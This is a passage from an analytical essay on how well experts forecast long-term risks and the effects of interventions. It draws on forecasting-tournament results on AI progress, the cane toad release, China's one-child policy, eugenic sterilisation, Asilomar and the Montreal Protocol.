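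We won't learn soon which estimate is more accurate by waiting to see whether humanity survives. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' figure implies a 99.2% chance of surviving the first ten years, and the superforecasters' figure implies a 99.9% chance.

The institute tried to find a quicker indicator of accuracy by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But people can be good at predicting others' opinions and still be wrong about the world, since a whole group could share a mistake. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 2023 newsletter article by two sceptics, concludes that the tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls". This seems fair for now, since their accuracy can't yet be shown. They could still be useful, because a government must act on some view of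 these risks and may do better with a carefully considered one.

### What the first answers showed

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat extending the trend. Tetlock and colleagues had also found that averaged forecasts were more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in them, with the largest gain for forecasts 25 years ahead.

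Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that AI systems reached on three standard tests of language models, and experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. These four results are not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models led to all of them.

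Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about green technology. A general tendency to expect progress may explain the experts' smaller error on AI better than any special insight into the field.

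The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose view of the long run to trust, but so far participants' accuracy on the 38 questions has had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks. The experts' better record also could not narrow the range of the nuclear-war forecasts of 1997, because experts and non-experts gave almost the same figures for 50 and 100 years. The tournament's result could change in 2030, when more of its questions will have answers.

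### Experts' forecasts of AI since 2025

The institute also runs a three-year panel that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. A minister who consults only one expert, even a candid one, will therefore see only about half of the variation. Nearly all of the panel's forecasts were also far more cautious than the warnings from heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent.

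Some of the panel's forecasts soon proved too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a competitive programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

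The panel's more recent forecasts are hard to reconcile with one another. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. But if task length kept growing at the pace they expected for the rest of 2026, it would pass eight hours during 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. They may also have given each question a number that felt reasonable without checking whether the two answers were consistent, much as some of the forecasters of 1997 did with nuclear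 war.

Researchers can also make mistakes in reporting such surveys. After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of a question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would later conclude. Expecting 30% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress was rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. A panelist could be quite sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid.

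The panel's forecasts of test scores were too low, which suggests that expertise in a technology doesn't keep people from misjudging how fast it will change. The dates these experts predict probably need wide margins of error in both directions.

### Events that have never happened

In a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt examine the prospects of forecasting the far future. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay written in response, they think forecasts over decades or centuries face severe difficulties, including incomplete data and systems in which small causes can have disproportionate effects. Another response, *When Decay Meets Stakes*, grants that forecasting skill declines the further ahead one looks, but argues that the far future can still deserve priority if the stakes grow fast enough. If skill halved every 25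 years, the stakes would have to double every 25 years to make up for it.

It is hard to find out how fast skill declines. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the experts' scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them. On those curves, just after 50 years, border forecasts become no better than saying 50% every time, while proliferation forecasts are still well ahead of that after a century. But three points over 25 years are weak evidence for the shape of a curve, and saying 50% every time is a very poor method when most things do not change. The curves also don't cover unprecedented events. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so the experts could compare North Korea with earlier cases, but there are no earlier cases to compare with the first uploaded mind.

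One method forecasters have for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that an event has some fixed but unknown yearly chance. After n years without the event, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next k years at k/(n + k + 1). Suppose the question is whether anyone will upload a human mind in the next 50 years. Starting the count with the first electronic computers, about 80 years ago, gives 38%. Starting it with the first descriptions of nerve cells, nearly 200 years ago, gives 20%, and counting only the last ten years, as the period of serious effort, gives 82%. Nobody has uploaded a mind in any of these periods, so the answer depends almost entirely on when the forecaster thinks the attempt began.

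A forecaster can also split an unprecedented event into more familiar steps. If uploading needs five advances, and each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 59%. If each has a 70% chance, it is 17%. This helps because specialists can argue about each step separately, and some steps, such as lowering the cost of scanning brain tissue, may have past data to extrapolate from. But modest errors in the probabilities of the steps compound into a large error in the result, and the forecaster may have missed a step or another route to uploading.

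The skill Tetlock's experts showed is therefore most likely to carry over to events like the ones they forecast. A specialist might well predict which countries will allow parents to edit their embryos' genes within ten years, since this would require clinics, money and legal changes that others can observe. I see much less reason to trust a specialist's estimate of how likely posthumans are to treat ordinary humans well in 2150.

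Even where experts forecast well, steering would also require them to predict how an intervention would change the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second reverses the two figures. Their Brier scores would be identical whatever happened. Yet if a foreign government were about to rescue the regime from collapse, the first would raise the forecast from 18% to 90%, and the second only to 20%.

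## Interventions that produced unintended results

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the American sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why people misjudge the effects of their own interventions. He gives five reasons.

Merton gives five reasons why actions have unintended results. People may not know what an action will do, either because nobody knows or because they don't have time to find out. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they don't consider the other effects, which Merton calls the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act regardless of the consequences. His example is the Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and whose resulting wealth weakened the austere faith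 that had made them work. Finally, a public prediction can change people's behaviour and so fail to come true, as in Popper's Oedipus effect. Merton suggests that Marx's forecast of deepening poverty encouraged workers to organise, which helped to prevent that poverty.

Merton insists that unanticipated consequences need not be bad. He also says they are hard to study, because it is difficult to know how much of what followed an action was due to it, and what people originally intended. People revise their stated aims afterwards, and Merton compares them to a rider who is thrown from his horse and says he was only dismounting.

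### Cane toads in Australia

Sugar growers in Queensland were losing cane to native beetle larvae, which ate the roots. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, a scientist from the industry's research bureau heard at a conference in 1932 that an American toad seemed to have reduced beetle numbers in Puerto Rico. In June 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery caught 102 of the toads in Hawaii. All but one survived the journey, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, and they bred so fast that the bureau could release 2,400 that August.

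Nobody had studied what the toads might do to other species, or even checked that they would eat the beetles. This was an obvious doubt, since toads stay on the ground, while the larvae live under it and the adult beetles fly. Yet The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* lists the national science body, the sugar industry, the Queensland government and the prime minister among the plan's backers. They were encouraged by the Argentinian moth that Australia had introduced in 1926 to control prickly pear, a foreign cactus, which had worked very well.

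The retired entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He reasoned that it had no enemies in Australia, ate almost anything and bred all year. Other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias". In December 1935 he persuaded the federal government to ban further releases, but the growers and the bureau lobbied against the ban, and the government lifted it the following September, according to EBSCO's *Cane Toads in Australia*.

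*A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020) reports that sugar production did not increase significantly after the release of cane toads in Australia. It suggests that the toads may have eaten some cane beetles but helped others survive by eating ants and poisoning lizards that preyed on the beetles. The toads may also have increased the number of rodents, which eat cane and can eat toads safely.

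Cane toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres. Their poison kills many of the predators that try to eat them. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports that yellow-spotted monitor lizards declined by more than 90% where toads arrived. Lace monitors also suffer at first, but are still common in many places that toads colonised long ago. But *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*, from Cane Toads in Oz, points out that keelback snakes and many birds eat toads without harm.

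The attempt to control the beetles failed because the bureau's scientists made an error. They generalised from Puerto Rico and from a moth that eats cactus, when they would have learned more from a cheap feeding trial. The growers fought the ban out of an immediate interest in saving their crop. Part of the damage to wildlife came from ignorance, since nobody understood how the toad's poison would affect Australian animals. Froggatt did not know how the toad would do most of its harm, but he correctly predicted that it would become a pest, and that forecast would have been specific enough to act on.

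### China's one-child policy

China's government restricted births in two stages. From the early 1970s, its "later, longer, fewer" campaign pressed people to marry later, wait longer between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates lasted throughout her life, fell from nearly six in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade. The government then limited most couples to one child, a policy it announced in an open letter in September 1980.

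Dialogue Earth's *Time to drop the one-child policy* says the letter aimed to keep the population under 1.2 billion until the end of the century. The letter warned that, at the birth rate at the time, there would be 1.3 billion people in 20 years. The 2000 census counted about 1.27 billion, closer to the warning than to the target.

The policy's best-known scientific advocate, the missile scientist Song Jian, calculated that China would have over four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. Whyte's *Be Careful What You Wish For* says that Song wanted no more than 700 million by then, though the party's leaders may have chosen the policy before they heard his argument. Some demographers objected that such a sudden fall in births would make the population age at an unprecedented speed, but officials dismissed this as a problem for later. Qiao's *From Decline of Fertility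 to Transition of Age Structure* (2001) quotes the open letter's assurance that "the phenomenon of ageing will not appear within this century". This was nearly correct, since only about 7% of people in China were 65 or over in 2000, but it covered just 20 years. The assurance also shows that the people who wrote the letter had heard of the danger.

The one-child policy harmed families immediately. Goodkind (2019) writes in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”* that nearly one in four Chinese women was sterilised in the early 1980s. Many parents wanted a son, and the 2010 census recorded about 118 boys for every 100 girls at birth, compared with a natural figure of about 105. The policy probably worsened this imbalance, but it was not the only cause, because South Korea, which had no birth quotas, also had a large surplus of boys.

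According to the demographer Tian, officials had presented the one-child rule as a special measure for a single generation, 25 or at most 30 years. It lasted 35. Since 2016 the government has allowed two children, then three, and has offered parents money. But in 2022 births were barely more than half the number in 2016, and the population shrank by 850,000. Whyte points out that the campaign's original goal was to end population growth and then reduce the population substantially. The decline was therefore intended, but the party's current leaders regard it as a potential crisis. This is more a failure to judge the value of an outcome than a failure to predict it.

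### How many births the policy prevented

Chinese officials have long claimed that birth control prevented 400 million births. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, trace the claim to a study by the family planning agency itself. The study extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in the birth rate in a straight line to 1998 and counted the gap between this line and the actual rate as 338 million prevented births. Officials rounded the total up over the years. At first they credited it to all birth control since 1970, but by 2009 they credited it to the one-child policy alone.

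Most specialists thought the figure absurd, but Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, argued that it was plausible. He estimated how large China's population would have become if its fertility had followed that of other countries. Using Vietnam, which resembled China in many ways but had a milder two-child policy, he estimated that China had 360 million fewer people in 2015 because of its restrictions since 1970. Using 16 countries that his critics had chosen, he got 520 million, of which he attributed 400 million to the one-child policy. Hvistendahl (2017), in *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar*, reported that some demographers called for the journal to withdraw the paper.

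In their reply, Wang and colleagues calculated that for the 400 million figure to be right, fertility without the one-child policy would have had to jump from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. They also objected to Vietnam as a comparison, because by 2015 China's income per person was more than three times Vietnam's. Thailand was a closer match after the mid-1980s, and its fertility fell to a level similar to China's without coercion.

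Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, tried to choose the comparison by a fixed rule. They built a "synthetic China" from a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen to make the average resemble China as closely as possible before each policy began. The estimated effect in any later year is

effect = F(China) − [w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …]

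where F is the fertility rate and the weights w add up to 1. They found that the campaign of the 1970s greatly reduced fertility, but that the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

Goodkind answered that the rule still left room for choice. Gaps in the data had excluded 123 of 187 countries, and the excluded countries tended to have higher fertility. South Korea, which was developing exceptionally fast, made up 75% of the synthetic China used to judge the one-child policy. Taken at face value, the result also implied that the policy had made China's population 70 million larger by 2015. Goodkind thinks fertility would have risen in the 1980s if the government had not tightened the rules, partly because couples would have had the children that the earlier campaign had made them postpone.

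I find both extremes hard to believe. Fertility has rarely risen anywhere as fast as the 400 million figure requires. But Goodkind cites evidence that parents had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer births in places where the fines were twice as high as elsewhere. That would be surprising if the one-child rule had made no difference, though those places may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't settle the size of the effect. Nearly half a century after the policy began, with census records for a billion people, experts still disagree by hundreds of millions about its effect. Anyone estimating that effect in advance would have had much less evidence.

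The dispute also affects how to judge Song's forecast. He predicted what would happen *without* drastic birth control, so he wasn't proved wrong when China never approached four billion people. If the restrictions prevented most of the growth, his warning may have been partly self-defeating, in Merton's sense. If development would have reduced fertility anyway, he was wrong to assume that it would stay at three. Merton's third source, immediate interest, explains the neglect of ageing better than ignorance does, because it takes only arithmetic to see that fewer births mean fewer workers later.

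### Eugenic sterilisation

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by controlling who had children, is the closest precedent for deliberately directing human biology. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Under these laws surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 between the 1930s and the 1970s, though not all against their will. Germany's 1933 law, which resembled an American model law, led to about 400,000 sterilisations.

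The harm to these people was no side effect, because the operation was the plan. What its advocates misjudged was how much it would change later generations. Many believed that "feeblemindedness", a loose label for low intelligence and sometimes for poverty or disapproved conduct, came from a single recessive gene, so that only people with two copies had the condition. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett worked out what would follow if that were true. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are of the harmful kind. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share q² of them have the condition. If none of those people have children, then after n generations q falls to

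q / (1 + nq)

If one person in 100 has the condition, the frequency of the recessive gene, q, is 0.1. Sterilising everyone with the condition in each generation would take about 22 generations to reduce this to one person in 1,000, and 90 generations, or more than two thousand years, to reduce it to one in 10,000. Progress is slow because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in healthy people who carry only one, and these carriers are not sterilised.

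The statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, replied in 1924 that the same formula gives a fall of 17% in the first generation, which he thought well worth having. He was right about the formula, but the fall is much smaller for rarer conditions. If one person in 10,000 has the condition at the start, the fall in the first generation is only 2%.

Both calculations assumed a gene that did not exist. Intelligence depends on very many genes, as well as on upbringing, schooling and health. Officials also often misjudged who lacked intelligence. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all mentally deficient, but the daughter later made her school's honour roll.

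In 1937 the psychologist and eugenicist Raymond Cattell predicted that average intelligence in Britain would fall by about three IQ points a generation, because parents with lower scores had more children. When he repeated his survey of ten-year-olds in Leicester thirteen years later, the average had risen by about one point, due to causes he had left out of his forecast. This refuted the forecast that was supposed to justify action, but not his claim about genes, since better conditions could have hidden a small inherited decline.

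Nazi Germany went furthest, murdering many psychiatric patients and sterilising others. In 2010 E. Fuller Torrey and Robert Yolken estimated that the regime had sterilised or killed at least 73% of people with schizophrenia in Germany. In the decades after the war, relatively few people had the illness, as expected, but doctors recorded a surprisingly high rate of new cases. The records are patchy, but they give no sign that these crimes achieved their stated purpose.

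In Merton's terms, error about heredity explains why the programmes did so little to improve it, and basic values help to explain why they continued after geneticists had exposed the error. Many supporters felt a duty to protect the nation or the race, and that duty didn't depend on a calculation. Punnett's arithmetic would not apply to parents who edit an embryo's genes, since editing could change a trait in one generation. The mistakes about intelligence are more relevant to gene editing, because a government that edited genes to produce better citizens would still need to know which genes affect a trait, what else those genes do, and whether the trait is worth having.

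### How often interventions go wrong

Downie (2023), writing for the amphibian charity Froglife, recommends that anyone proposing to solve an ecological problem with a foreign species keep the cane toad in mind. This is reasonable, but people remember the toad because it was a disaster. A list of disasters cannot show how often they happen unless we also know how many similar attempts were made, including the forgotten ones.

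Biological control is one of the few fields with such a count, and it shows that the toad's failure to control beetles was typical. *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 1,764 of 2,384 natural enemies used against insects and similar pests (74%) failed to give even some control, as did 277 of 449 used against weeds (62%).

A success rate of 26% can still be useful if failures do little harm, because several species can be tried against the same pest. If three are tried and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 59%. Some successes have also been very large. A South American wasp controlled the cassava mealybug in Africa, and an Australian ladybird controlled an insect that attacked citrus trees in California.

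Serious harm seems to be much rarer than failure. In 2014 Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 agents released against weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant adverse effect on other plants. One of the worst exceptions was the moth whose success in clearing Australia of prickly pear had encouraged Australians to try the toad. Elsewhere the moth has attacked native cacti.

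The risk of releasing a toad was not necessarily under 1%, because nearly all the agents in that review were insects and mites, and many had been tested to check that they ate little except the target weed. The toad eats almost anything, and nobody tested it. Researchers also find only the harm they look for, and the first survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife appeared 40 years after its release. Even a rare disaster can outweigh many small gains. If 99 releases each bring 1 unit of benefit and the hundredth does 200 units of damage, the programme has done more harm than good.

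Nobody has made a comparable count of attempts to change human populations. A full count would include Thailand's voluntary family planning programme and many successful public health measures.

### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people were far too ready to expect such failures. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against reform, including those against the French Revolution, votes for ordinary people and the welfare state. He found the same three arguments each time. Perversity is the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Futility is the claim that it will change nothing important, and jeopardy is the claim that it will endanger something valuable that people already have.

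Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes have these results, but he complained that opponents assert them almost by reflex, with little evidence. He thought Merton's idea had narrowed in later use until "unintended" came to mean "bad", although many side effects are welcome. Compulsory schooling, for example, made it easier for mothers to take jobs. He also noted that perversity and futility are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that society reacts violently to interference and the second that interference hardly affects it.

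Evidence from Shine and colleagues indicates that the toad was futile as a remedy for beetles. It may have been slightly perverse, possibly because the loss of ants and lizards allowed more beetles to survive. The greatest damage was to wildlife, which comes closest to jeopardy. A person in 1935 who relied on a general belief that interventions backfire would have been looking for an increase in beetles rather than harm to wildlife.

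Most of those who argued that the one-child policy had little effect on births were opponents of coercion, so the futility argument does not belong only to conservatives. They also blamed the policy for rapid ageing and a shortage of girls. Goodkind asks how it could have had these consequences if it barely affected how many children people had, which is the tension Hirschman identified. Part of the answer may be that the campaign of the 1970s caused much of the fall in births, and so much of the ageing. The later one-child rule could also have devastated individual families and encouraged them to abort girls while changing the national number of births only a little. But a critic who says that development would have reduced births just as fast cannot also blame the one-child rule for most of the ageing.

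It is fair to call sterilisation futile as a way of changing heredity, but its futility doesn't adequately explain why it was wrong. Even if feeblemindedness had come from a single gene and the operations had removed it, the state would still have mutilated hundreds of thousands of people. Someone who objects to a plan only because it won't work has no reason to object once a more effective method appears.

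### Surprises and ignored warnings

Nobody could have foreseen some of these consequences. The inventors of chlorofluorocarbons could not have known that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer, nor could Daimler have known that his engine would affect the climate. Nobody in 1935 could have predicted how the toad would affect the sugar harvest through ants, lizards and rodents, and researchers are still unsure about these effects. The shortage of girls in China was also hard to predict in 1980, because cheap ultrasound scans, which later let parents learn a baby's sex before birth, contributed to it.

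But somebody had predicted many of the worst results in these cases. Froggatt warned about the toad within months of its release, demographers warned about ageing before the one-child policy had properly begun, and Punnett published his calculation ten years before the Supreme Court ruled against Carrie Buck. In each case the people with power did not use what was known. More accurate forecasts would not have helped them much, because they lacked a reason to listen.

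A sound warning is easier to recognise afterwards than at the time. In 1935 one retired entomologist, Froggatt, disagreed with almost every relevant expert, and experts who agree are usually a better guide than a lone critic. Shine and Phillips, in *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, add that scientists who later tried to predict the toads' spread and impact also failed. Froggatt's warning deserved attention mainly because the bureau could easily have tested part of it, just as the demographers' warning could have been checked with only a calculation. The bureau already had toads in an enclosure, and could have offered them beetles or offered a few toads to native lizards.

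To judge how reliable warnings are, we need to count the false ones as well as the correct ones, just as we need to count successful interventions alongside failures. Someone who opposed every release of a foreign species would have been right about the cane toad, but would also have blocked the ladybird in California and the wasp in Africa's cassava fields, both of which controlled crop pests.

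## Attempts to direct or restrain a technology

Governments and scientists have often tried to stop a technology, slow it down or confine it to safe uses. Allenby thinks such attempts mostly fail. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a theory that would explain why, though it also implies that some should succeed.

### Dafoe on competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and changes society regardless of what people want. Many historians and sociologists reject it because they find that the people who developed particular machines argued, changed their minds and ran into dead ends. In February 2025, when he was directing work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast that scholars who study decisions up close tend to find free choice, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that nobody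 chose. He thinks both can be right, just as the wind can explain ripples on the sea while the moon explains its tides.

Dafoe attributes the long trends to competition for military and economic power. A society can ignore a new technology, but if a rival adopts it and gains an advantage, the society must eventually copy the rival or lose resources to it. Some critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Nobody has to intend this result. It doesn't require a war either, since leaders who fear falling behind will adopt the technology early. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion.

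A simple calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose that one country has a share s of the world's wealth and adopts a technology that makes its wealth grow 2% a year faster than everyone else's. After t years, the ratio of its wealth to the rest of the world's is

s/(1 − s) × 1.02^t

If the country starts with a tenth of the world's wealth, it has 45% after a century and 85% after two centuries. But if the technology adds only 0.2% a year, the country still has less than 12% after a century, and the others could do without the technology for a very long time.

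Restraint should therefore be easier when a technology gives little advantage, when competition is weak, or when all rivals hold back together. The theory risks explaining any outcome, however, if we decide whether a technology was useful by looking at whether people adopted it. A fair test has to judge usefulness independently of adoption.

### Japan's guns and other supposed bans

Dafoe's main historical example is Japan, which is also on Allenby's list of failed bans. In the usual story, Japan's rulers gave up guns in the seventeenth century and went back to the sword for two hundred years, until Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships in 1853 and showed how weak the country had become. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made the story famous in a 1979 book. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review of the book, reports that Perrin thought the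 story proved that people can control technology. The reviewer doubted that a closed, feudal country in a long period of peace could prove this.

Japanese historians have a more basic objection, that Japan never gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, summarises their findings. In 1687 peasants in the domain of Matsumoto had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households of one mountain district had 436 hunting guns, and by 1836 they had 586. After a great uprising in 1637–38, one lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them the next year.

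The rulers restricted how people used guns. In a 1610 order, they threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons to settle a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also seem to have had an informal understanding not to fire on each other. When peasants took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Village officials decided who could be trusted with a gun, and refused one man because they thought he was selfish.

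Japan had no general ban on firearms, so Allenby can't count it as a ban that failed. Dafoe was also wrong to tell 80,000 Hours that Japan "uninvented" firearms and lost the technology, but his theory fits the corrected history quite well. Gunmakers' output fell steeply in the late seventeenth century, and their designs changed little, but Japan had almost no wars in which better guns would have helped. Japan suffered for this lack of progress when a stronger rival appeared. The understanding between lords and peasants lasted much longer than most treaties, probably because both sides benefited and each would have known at once if the other had broken it.

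The rest of Allenby's examples are mixed. He mentions an informal Chinese ban on gunpowder, but Chinese armies kept using muskets and cannon. The historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that they fell behind Europe's mainly after a long peace began in the mid-eighteenth century. Allenby says that the European Union tried and failed to keep out genetically modified crops. It failed to stop other countries from growing them, but its own farmers grow hardly any, apart from one type of maize, mostly in Spain. The American limits on stem cell research, announced in 2001, restricted federal funding but didn't ban the work. Allenby is right that some states set up their own programmes and that some scientists moved abroad. He is probably also right that universities can't stop students from taking stimulants to help them study, since thousands of people have prescriptions and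 nobody can see who shares the pills.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents. Scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, produce toxins or resist antibiotics.

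In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, although many protested. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The American government issued similar guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

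MIRI's *New report* (2015) observes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case in which scientists spotted a danger early and reduced it. But there may have been very little danger to reduce. According to Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), the overwhelming view now is that the people who saw no risk were right. Scientists have done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, with no documented harm to public health.

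That record puts a limit on the average risk, because small risks add up over many experiments. If each experiment had more than a one in 100 million chance of causing a disaster, there would have been less than a 5% chance of completing 300 million of them safely. But the experiments were mostly harmless, so we can infer little from that limit about the risk of deliberately making a virus more dangerous. The early rules may also have prevented some of the riskiest experiments.

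Asilomar therefore probably deserves little credit for the absence of disasters. But Berg thinks the scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch them argue, and that this helped them avoid restrictive laws. This is plausible, though Berg is judging a conference he helped organise. He also admits the participants foresaw little of what followed. New drugs took longer than they expected, and very few realised how thoroughly the technique would change biology.

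Their caution was still reasonable in 1975, because nobody had the data to rule out a disaster and the moratorium delayed their work by about seven months. It was also a good time to act. Katja Grace notes in her study of Asilomar for MIRI that few laboratories had much to lose, because the technology was only a few years old.

But competition had already begun. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Restraint lasted where scientists could see what their rivals were doing and broke down where a government could hide its work, as Dafoe's theory would predict.

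The conference left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans, which Berg says were still far off. He doubts that the same approach would work for altering human embryos. In 1975 scientists settled the matter before a determined opposition had formed, and nearly all of them wanted the research to continue. Disputes about embryos involve religious and ethical convictions that people are much less willing to compromise on.

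### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were first developed to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found a substitute that was neither toxic nor flammable. Midgley showed this to an audience of chemists in 1930 by breathing some in and blowing out a candle with it.

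In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects people from that light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in turn.

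Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but nobody knew how large it was. In 1979 the US National Research Council estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, and by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this loss, because chemists had overlooked reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

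In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty had scientists review the evidence regularly and let members tighten the limits, so they did not need an accurate forecast. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

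Countries have now phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty controls. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the most common CFC stays in the air for about 100 years on average. If all emissions stopped today, about 61% of that CFC would still be in the air in 50 years. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2025, American government scientists ranked that year's Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

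The Montreal Protocol deserves most of the credit for protecting the ozone layer. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. Comparing the real world with that one overstates the treaty's effect, because governments would surely have acted before then. But the chemistry is well understood, so the treaty's effect is much less open to dispute than the number of births China's one-child policy prevented.

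Scientists can also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. Some of the replacement gases warm the climate, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

This success is consistent with Dafoe's argument. CFCs gave no country a military advantage, and manufacturers could replace them fairly cheaply. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Because the treaty limited trade, a country could lose business by staying outside it, so competition encouraged countries to join.

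### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because few technologies give a country more military power. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said that "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

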